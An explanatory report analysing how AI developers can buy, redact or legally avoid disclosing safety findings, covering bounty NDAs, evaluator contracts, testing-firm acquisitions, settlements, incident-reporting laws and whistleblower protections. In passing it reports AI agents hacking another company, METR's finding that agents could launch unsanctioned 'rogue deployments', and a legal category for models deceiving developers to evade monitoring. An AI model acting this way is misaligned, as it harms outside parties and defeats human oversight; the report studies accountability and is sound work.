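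METR has gained more freedom to publish over time. When it tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it was under an NDA and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Later agreements allowed publication but required METR to submit certain reports for the company's approval. After the GPT-5 evaluation in August 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions from the published version, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

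For the *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and none of the companies had the right to approve the final text. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies could still redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

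A company could also withdraw without any public announcement, at any point until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, so a company could have read an alarming one, withdrawn, and left the public unaware that it had ever taken part. That would have been close to catch and kill, except that the company would have given METR access to its models instead of money. There is no sign that any company did this, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting it.

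METR's latest work with Anthropic has better terms. Anthropic now gives a METR team access similar to an employee's and has agreed that METR will publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't make all of its safety evidence public, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine that evidence and publish their reasoning instead, and says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it would struggle to do this work without Anthropic's cooperation.

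The first big test of these terms came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

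That right makes a finding much harder to conceal, because readers learn that something is missing. But they still can't check the conclusions for themselves. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

Evaluators can also publish criticism of a company that gives them access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and said its conclusion was not adequately supported. Among other problems, METR found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

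A developer can also limit a finding by deciding what the evaluator may investigate. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the researchers' conclusions.

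That assurance covers only the week they studied. Many of the key events happened that week, and a short investigation needs limits, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own 37-page account for what happened before and after.

Contracts like these matter most for internal models and incidents. Once a model is public, METR can test it without the developer's help, as it did with several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But nobody outside OpenAI could have learned what its agents were writing to each other without OpenAI's records.

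### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, created to test AI models. OpenAI paid for most of it and for a time controlled whether Epoch could disclose the funding. The case shows what a developer can get an outside tester to agree to, although no safety finding was buried, since the benchmark measures mathematical ability.

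OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 math problems for the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, and asked for it before announcing the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI agreed only in time for the December 20 announcement of its o3 model, which it said had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch's paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support.

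Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role either. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and told critics that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. But the contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch accepts that it should have communicated with them more systematically, so OpenAI's terms only partly explain the secrecy.

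OpenAI could see the solutions to most of the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them. Epoch was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that Epoch could check OpenAI's results independently.

Epoch may test any model on FrontierMath and publish the score without OpenAI's approval, even if it embarrasses OpenAI. But it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, which makes its results harder for other researchers to check.

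A developer could use similar terms for a safety test. If it secretly funded the test and owned the questions, readers might take a good score as independent evidence that the model was safe. A stricter contract could also let the developer withhold a bad score, which Epoch's contract did not allow.

### Buying the tester

A developer that buys a testing company gets its staff, its tools and any unpublished findings it owns. The developer can then decide what the company publishes, without negotiating over each finding.

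On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software helps businesses find and fix security problems in AI systems during development. OpenAI planned to add the technology to Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI agents. It did not disclose the price. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reports that the data company PitchBook had valued Promptfoo at $119 million after a funding round the year before.

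Nothing about OpenAI's deal to buy Promptfoo suggests that it wanted to hide anything. Business customers want to test agents before trusting them with real work, so OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to buy the company. Promptfoo's last known valuation was more than two thousand times OpenAI's top reward for a biological jailbreak, so buying the company would be a very expensive way to withhold one report.

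The purchase could still reduce what the public learns. Promptfoo had published its own tests, including a 2025 study of the political questions that a DeepSeek model refused to answer. Its staff now work for OpenAI and would presumably need its approval to publish a similar test of an OpenAI model. The testing software is open source, and OpenAI said it would keep improving it, SecurityWeek reported. Even if OpenAI stopped, others could keep using and adapting the versions already released.

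Who buys a testing company partly determines what happens to its public work. The networking company Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm, in 2024, and in January 2025 the firm's team reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. Cisco sells security products, so publicising other companies' flaws helps its business. In August 2025, Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, which made tools for evaluating AI applications, and Humanloop closed its platform soon afterwards. Humanloop's customers lost a product they used to test their own systems, but there is no evidence that Humanloop had damaging findings about Anthropic.

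The best evidence that companies sometimes buy things to shelve them comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies. They compared whether development continued after a project was bought by a company that already had a similar drug and after one was bought by a company that didn't. They counted two drugs as similar if they treated the same type of condition by the same biological mechanism.

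Acquired drug projects were 23.4% less likely to continue if the buyer had a similar drug. The drop was greatest when the buyer faced little competition or its own patent was far from expiring, which is when a new rival would have cost it most. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer aimed to end the project and prevent competition. These deals were unusually common just below the size at which US law requires companies to notify competition authorities.

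The economists inferred the buyers' motives from a pattern across thousands of projects. That method would be hard to apply to purchases of AI testing firms because there are so few. SecurityWeek counted 426 cybersecurity mergers and acquisitions in 2025, only 13 of which involved AI companies. To establish the motive for any single purchase, investigators would need internal documents or testimony like Pecker's.

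A safety finding is also harder to suppress than a drug, because another researcher may find the same jailbreak next month, while a rival can't easily recreate a patented drug that took years to develop. But the law may offer less protection against suppressing a safety finding. In 2017, the drug company Mallinckrodt paid $100 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission and several states that a business it owned had illegally bought the rights to a potential competitor to its own expensive drug. Competition law applied because the purchase kept a rival product off the market. A developer that bought a small testing firm to hide a flaw might not reduce competition, so competition law might not apply.

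### Employment and exit contracts

A developer doesn't need to buy findings from its own employees, because their confidentiality agreements usually cover what they learn at work. But it may want to stop former employees from criticising it in general terms, which an ordinary confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, as the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). The agreement also forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused, and said the equity he was risking made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

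The deal cost OpenAI less than McDougal's contract cost AMI, because AMI paid McDougal with its own money, while OpenAI offered its employees something they thought they already had. The promise was also broader than a typical agreement about a story or a jailbreak, because it covered opinions as well as facts. A former employee could have broken it by saying that OpenAI's published safety plans were inadequate.

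After Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within days, OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement promises, unless the promises were mutual, and said it would remove such terms from its standard exit documents.

OpenAI bought silence before it knew what, if anything, each person might say, so it may have had no particular finding to withhold. It isn't clear how many safety concerns the agreements kept private while they were in force, because someone who had signed could not safely explain what they were leaving out.

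In a more recent dispute, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

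The researchers rejected that account in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

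It is hard to judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts may be partly right, since someone could break a confidentiality policy while sincerely trying to help an evaluator. OpenAI didn't buy the researchers' silence, and all three were identified with public criticism of the company within hours of its statement.

The dismissals matter more for the people who stayed. The three researchers fear that the company's communications about their dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If employees believe that talking to METR could get them fired, they may tell it less. METR could then miss an important finding even if it had every right to publish its conclusions. Whistleblower law protects some disclosures, but a cautious employee may not want to rely on it.

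### Settlements with injured people

A developer sued over an injury can offer a confidential settlement, paying the injured person to drop the case and promise not to discuss the settlement's terms and sometimes the facts. The injured person may have good reasons to accept, including medical bills, legal costs and a wish for privacy.

Some companies have settled quickly. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with members of her family less than two weeks later and did not disclose the terms. The crash was already national news, and the settlement didn't stop the National Transportation Safety Board from investigating. The board later found that Uber's software had not been designed to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. If the investigators had depended on a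 lawsuit to obtain Uber's records, the public might never have learned this.

Chatbot companies have settled too. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle her case and several brought by other families, again without publishing the terms. By then Garcia had described her son's death in court filings, in interviews and to a US Senate subcommittee, so the settlement came too late to keep her allegations secret.

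A settlement at that stage can still keep evidence from the public. In a lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers can demand the company's internal messages and test results, and a trial can make them public. If the case settles before trial, the documents the lawyers have seen may stay confidential. Those documents could be more useful than the original complaint, because they might show whether the company knew about the flaw before anyone was hurt.

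A developer would have the best chance of hiding an incident by settling before the injured person sued or spoke to a reporter. Such a deal could meet all four tests for hush money in substance, even if the developer also fixed the flaw. It would also be very hard to detect, so the known settlements are probably a biased sample. They mostly involve people who had already gone public or accidents that no company could have hidden.

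### Brokers and insurers

A broker could buy and withhold a finding for a developer, as AMI did with stories for Trump. Companies that trade in software flaws already buy exclusive rights from finders and resell them. One of the best known, Zerodium, offered up to $2.5 million in 2019 for a way to take over an Android phone without the owner doing anything. It sold to government customers, in what Moussouris called the offence market.

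The beneficiary there is whoever wants to exploit the flaw, not the company that made the software. In AI, the same business could serve the developer. A broker could buy jailbreaks from independent researchers, make no promises about publication and sell exclusive control to the developer. Like McDougal, the researchers might not know whose interests the buyer was serving or how much their silence was worth. The developer could then truthfully say that it had never paid them.

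A broker would be a somewhat risky partner, because it would know about the flaw and might keep a copy of the evidence, as AMI reportedly did with its celebrity stories. It could later ask for more money or sell the same jailbreak to someone who wanted to use it. A developer that mainly wanted to fix the flaw would do better to deal with the finder directly.

Insurers could influence whether a finding stays secret without buying it. Liability policies commonly forbid a company to admit fault or settle without the insurer's consent, and an insurer that pays for a settlement will usually want to discourage similar claims. The insurer might therefore press for confidentiality even when the developer is willing to publish.

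Something similar already happens after data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and technical investigators. They found that lawyers, whom insurers often help to choose, tightly restrict who sees the investigators' conclusions and sometimes ask the investigators not to write a report, to keep damaging evidence out of future lawsuits. As a result, even the company's own security staff may not learn everything about how the attackers got in.

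An AI developer's lawyers could handle an incident in the same way, and there might then be no written finding for anyone to buy, leak or demand in court.

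## Which reports must be made whatever a contract says?

Lawyers can't cancel a legal duty to report an incident, though they may be able to keep it out of a company's files. In the European Union and California, AI developers must tell a government agency about certain serious incidents, whatever they have agreed with the person who found the problem. These duties mostly begin only after serious harm, though, and the agencies can usually keep the reports from the public. No law in force in December 2026 clearly requires a developer to report a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone.

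### Incident reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for "high-risk" systems, which are used for sensitive tasks like screening job applicants.

Under Article 55, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

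- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

This duty has applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

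The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

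Following the code helps a developer show that it has obeyed the Act, but doesn't guarantee compliance. As European Parliament Research explains, only following official technical standards creates a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

For high-risk systems, Article 73 sets similar deadlines. The provider must tell the national authority within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure is affected. But in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

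The delay's effect on incident reports is slightly unclear. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a blog post by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the delayed sections include the test for which systems count as high-risk, which takes effect on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the relevant date, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

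The Digital Omnibus also created a duty that a jailbreak report could trigger directly. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. According to the EU regulation's introduction, this includes correcting "observed or reported misuse", even when users have found a way around the safeguards. A finder's report could therefore oblige a provider to fix the problem, but the provider would not have to publish the report or pass it to a regulator.

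Since September 11, 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers of hardware and software to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products such as phone and desktop apps, including the online services those apps need to work, but generally not to services people use only through a website. If criminals were using a bug in a chatbot app to steal customers' data, the developer would have to report it. Whether a jailbreak counts as a "vulnerability" under the Act is much less clear, because a jailbroken model can explain how to make a poison while every customer's device and data remain secure.

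### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Such a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

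SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

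A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

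SB 53 leaves out some alarming events because only its deception category can apply when nobody has suffered any harm, and that category concerns what a model does to its own developer. If a developer's agents hack another company, as OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and nobody is hurt and the losses are modest, the developer must report the attack only if the agents also deceived the developer in the way described above. The EU's Code of Practice is broader because a serious cyberattack can be reportable in itself.

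All frontier developers have the same duty to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty for failing to do so, of up to $1 million per violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The law defines critical safety incidents as California does but gives developers less time to report them, 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also notes this difference.

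New York's deadline is shorter and harder to avoid. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer can't delay the deadline just by putting off a formal conclusion. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when that happened. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

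| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer to AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay (2–15 days under the code) | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to national authority | Serious incident | 2–15 days | Little practical effect until December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer to cybersecurity authorities | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Yes |
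| California SB 53 | Developer to Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days (24 hours if danger is imminent) | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer to Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours (24 hours if danger is imminent) | From January 1, 2027 |

Congress could override both state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by December 2026.

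### Telling a regulator without telling the public

A developer can obey all these laws without the public hearing about an incident. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office will combine the incidents and remove identifying details, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. New York's first such report is due in 2028. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information they receive and creates no general duty to publish incident reports.

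The California Legislature justified this secrecy by finding that the reports could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. But the exemption has no end date and, like the bounty NDAs, covers the fact that an incident happened as well as the dangerous details.

Reports to a government can still have major consequences, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 showed. Officials who receive a report can investigate, warn other agencies or press the developer for a fix, which they can't do if only the developer and finder know. But customers can't consider a private report when deciding whether to trust a model, and researchers can't check whether the agency responded well.

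The Cyber Resilience Act does more to inform the people at risk. A manufacturer must tell affected users about an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must also publicly disclose information about vulnerabilities they have fixed. They may delay disclosure in justified cases to give users time to install the update. Software companies will therefore have to disclose that a flaw existed and that they fixed it, which is the kind of information Anthropic's biological bounty forbids finders to reveal.

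SB 53 requires some publication, mainly when a developer releases a model. A large developer must then publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how much third-party evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why. If someone finds a jailbreak a month after release, the developer doesn't have to mention it until it releases a new or substantially modified model, and it may not have to mention it then either.

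The law also bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that paid for a universal biological jailbreak and then announced that nobody had found one could be breaking the law. It could lawfully say nothing, provided its silence didn't make its other statements misleading.

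### Laws that override a promise of silence

These reporting duties fall on companies, so they don't by themselves release a finder from an NDA. Other laws protect people who speak despite having promised not to, but most cover only workers or only certain kinds of wrongdoing.

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The same applies to reports that the developer has violated the law's safety and reporting rules. Employees need only have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, but it doesn't list journalists.

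A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can rely on an older California law that protects reports of legal violations. Bounty hunters and unpaid researchers are usually not employees, so neither law would normally protect them. New York's law protects even fewer people. Its final version left out the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

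Outside researchers have more protection under Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The rule forbids anyone to impede "an individual" from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The individual need not be an employee. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million after the SEC found that it had asked clients to sign agreements that kept them from contacting the agency voluntarily. The SEC has also applied the rule to companies whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange.

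In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements with its staff broke this rule. They alleged that employees needed permission before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

Rule 21F-17 covers only reports of possible securities violations, and a dangerous jailbreak is not in itself a securities violation. The rule would protect a researcher's report only if she had reason to think that the developer might have misled investors, for example by telling them its safeguards had never failed after paying her for proof that they had. She could then take her evidence to the SEC despite the NDA, but not to a newspaper.

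US trade-secret law has a similar exception. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, any individual, not only an employee, may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But this immunity covers claims under trade-secret law, and a developer might sue for breach of contract instead. The researcher would then have to argue that enforcing the NDA against her would violate public policy.

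The EU's Whistleblower Directive offers the broadest protection of these laws. It covers people who learn about breaches of certain EU laws through their work, including former employees, job applicants, volunteers and self-employed contractors. A contract cannot waive their rights. They may disclose confidential information if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is necessary to reveal a breach. Since August 2, 2026, the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

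The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A person can generally go to the press if the authorities haven't taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

A bounty hunter who regularly tests models for money could claim this protection by arguing that she is self-employed and found the flaw through her work. That argument is much harder for an ordinary user who stumbles on a jailbreak at home. Even the bounty hunter would need reasonable grounds to believe that the developer had broken the law, and a developer doesn't necessarily break the law by selling a model that somebody has jailbroken.

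| Protection | Does it cover outside researchers? | What they may report | Can they tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | Possible securities violations | No |
| US trade-secret immunity | Yes, but perhaps not against contract claims | Suspected violations of law | No |
| California SB 53 | No | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Possibly, if they found the problem through paid work | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | In limited circumstances |

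### A bounty hunter's jailbreak, before and after harm

Suppose a freelance researcher joins a developer's private bounty and signs an NDA with no end date. She finds a universal jailbreak that gets the model to give detailed help with a biological weapon, and she reports it. The developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full, sells its model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. Nobody else is known to have used the jailbreak.

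In California, the developer doesn't have to report the finding. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the dangers SB 53 is meant to address, but the risk hasn't materialised and the model hasn't deceived its developer, so there has been no critical safety incident. The researcher can submit a report herself, because the state's reporting system is open to the public. But that system is also for critical safety incidents, the office doesn't have to review reports from the public, and nothing in SB 53 protects her from a claim that she broke the NDA.

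In the EU, the jailbreak isn't a serious incident because it hasn't led to any harm. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply either, since no malicious actor has exploited the jailbreak. The developer must still assess and reduce the systemic risks of its model. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to update their safety report for the AI Office if they have reason to believe their case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. A severe enough jailbreak could meet that test, but the developer would be the first to judge whether it did, and would not have to publish the full report.

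So the developer could pay the researcher, fix the jailbreak and never disclose it. It could also leave the jailbreak unfixed for a while without missing an incident-reporting deadline, though it might be breaching its duty to manage the risk. The whistleblower laws would probably not help the researcher unless she had evidence that the developer was misleading investors or breaking another law.

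Suppose that, several months later, a man discovers the same technique and uses the model's instructions to make a toxin that kills one person in France. The EU duty arises at once because a single death is enough, even if the model contributed only indirectly. Under the code, the developer must tell the AI Office within ten days of learning that its model was involved. It might not learn this for a long time if police don't find the killer's conversations or don't share them.

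California's SB 53 probably still doesn't require a report. It covers harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which it defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A single death is arguably a small-scale result of the same risk, but the more natural reading is that the harm must reach the threshold. The law also excludes a risk from information that was already publicly accessible in substantially similar form. If the man could have found the same instructions in a library, the developer might have nothing to report.

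If the toxin had killed 60 people and the model had contributed materially, the developer would have to report to California within 15 days of discovering the incident, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if more people were in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York would require a report within 72 hours if the model was developed, deployed or operating there.

The researcher's NDA still binds her after these deaths. If she recognises her technique in a news report, she can't assume she may tell a journalist that the developer had known about it for months. But if she now suspects that the developer broke the law, for instance by failing to report the incident, she would have a stronger basis for going to a government official in confidence. If she is a professional tester in Europe, she might also be able to rely on the Whistleblower Directive.

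A member of the developer's safety team would be better protected in California. If he had reasonable cause to believe that the jailbreak created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, he could have told the attorney general before anyone died, whatever his contract said. He could have done so even though the company itself had no duty to report the danger.

### How liability can discourage records

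The families of those who died could sue the developer, and the researcher's report might become their best evidence. To prove negligence, they would usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger. A dated description of the jailbreak and the developer's own severity rating would make it very hard for the developer to claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

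This gives developers a reason to avoid creating such records. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for sharing safety information with governments and other developers. They list legal liability among the main obstacles, since disclosure could expose a developer to more lawsuits. They add that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

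The reporting laws can make this problem worse because most of them depend on what a developer knows. A company that never investigates an unusual conversation may never "discover" an incident. In a case with many victims, damages could also far exceed California's $1 million penalty. A developer that cared only about its legal costs might risk the penalty rather than write a report that plaintiffs could later try to obtain.

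US evidence law solves only part of this. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs generally can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent before it. The rule is meant to keep companies from leaving a danger in place for fear that fixing it will be taken as an admission of fault. It doesn't cover a warning the company received before anyone was hurt.

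But ignorance is a poor defence, because courts in negligence cases ask what a reasonable developer should have known as well as what this one did know. A developer that refuses to test for jailbreaks may look careless if its competitors all do. Good records can also help a defendant show that it took a report seriously and fixed the problem quickly. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to document serious incidents, and SB 53 can penalise a large developer for ignoring its own published procedures for identifying such incidents.

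Liability may discourage AI developers from testing or keeping records, but how strongly is uncertain. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, raised this possibility but did not measure the effect. They suggested protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. Such protection could also weaken the claims of people injured by a known flaw.

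A developer that fears a lawsuit over a flaw has a stronger reason to buy the finder's silence, but doing so creates more evidence. The contract and the payment would show when the developer learned of the flaw and how much it was willing to pay to keep the flaw secret. An NDA generally can't stop a court from ordering the finder to testify.

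## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

AMI could only publish Karen McDougal's story or withhold it. An AI developer that buys a jailbreak report can also use it to fix the model, so it has a legitimate reason to pay even if it would like the report to stay secret. The comparison with catch and kill is therefore weakest for jailbreaks. It is stronger for a bad test result or an incident that has already happened, because the developer can learn from those but can't undo them, and it may be the main party that publicity would hurt.

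### Five deals and four tests

The McDougal deal meets all four tests for catch and kill, and Uber's payment to its hackers comes close. The usual AI arrangements meet some of the tests, but there is no evidence that any AI developer has met the test of intent.

| Deal | Did the finder give up control for payment? | Does silence mainly benefit whoever the finding would embarrass? | Did the buyer want to hide it? | Does the secrecy last until the finding no longer matters? |
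|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI and McDougal | Yes, for $150,000 | Yes, Trump | Yes, AMI admitted it | Yes, past the election |
| Uber and the hackers | Yes, for $100,000 | Mostly, though deleting the data also protected customers | Very probably | Uber's new chief executive ended it after about a year |
| AI bounty under an NDA | Yes, though some finders go unpaid | Not before a fix, but largely afterwards | No evidence | Possibly, since some NDAs have no published end date |
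| Evaluation contract with a publication veto | Yes, for a fee or access | Only if the result is bad | Not at signing, but perhaps when the developer uses the veto | As long as the developer withholds consent |
| Acquired testing firm | Yes, the owners sell the whole firm | Only if the firm holds damaging findings about the buyer | No evidence in known AI deals | The buyer decides |

The evaluation contract is the hardest to classify, because neither side knows when signing what the tests will find. A developer with a veto over publication has in effect bought an option to publish a good result and withhold a bad one. METR's recent agreements gave developers no such veto, but other evaluators may not get the same terms. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups test its models during training. It named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let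 outside groups test its models during training*), so it was unclear whether those groups would be free to publish.

An acquirer usually wants much more than any single finding. Security Boulevard reported that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already used Promptfoo's tools when OpenAI agreed to buy it. Some buyers also have little reason to protect a model developer, because companies that depend on AI generally want to hear about its flaws. *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Beacon bought the testing firm Haize Labs in September 2026 to use its work at 45 software companies.

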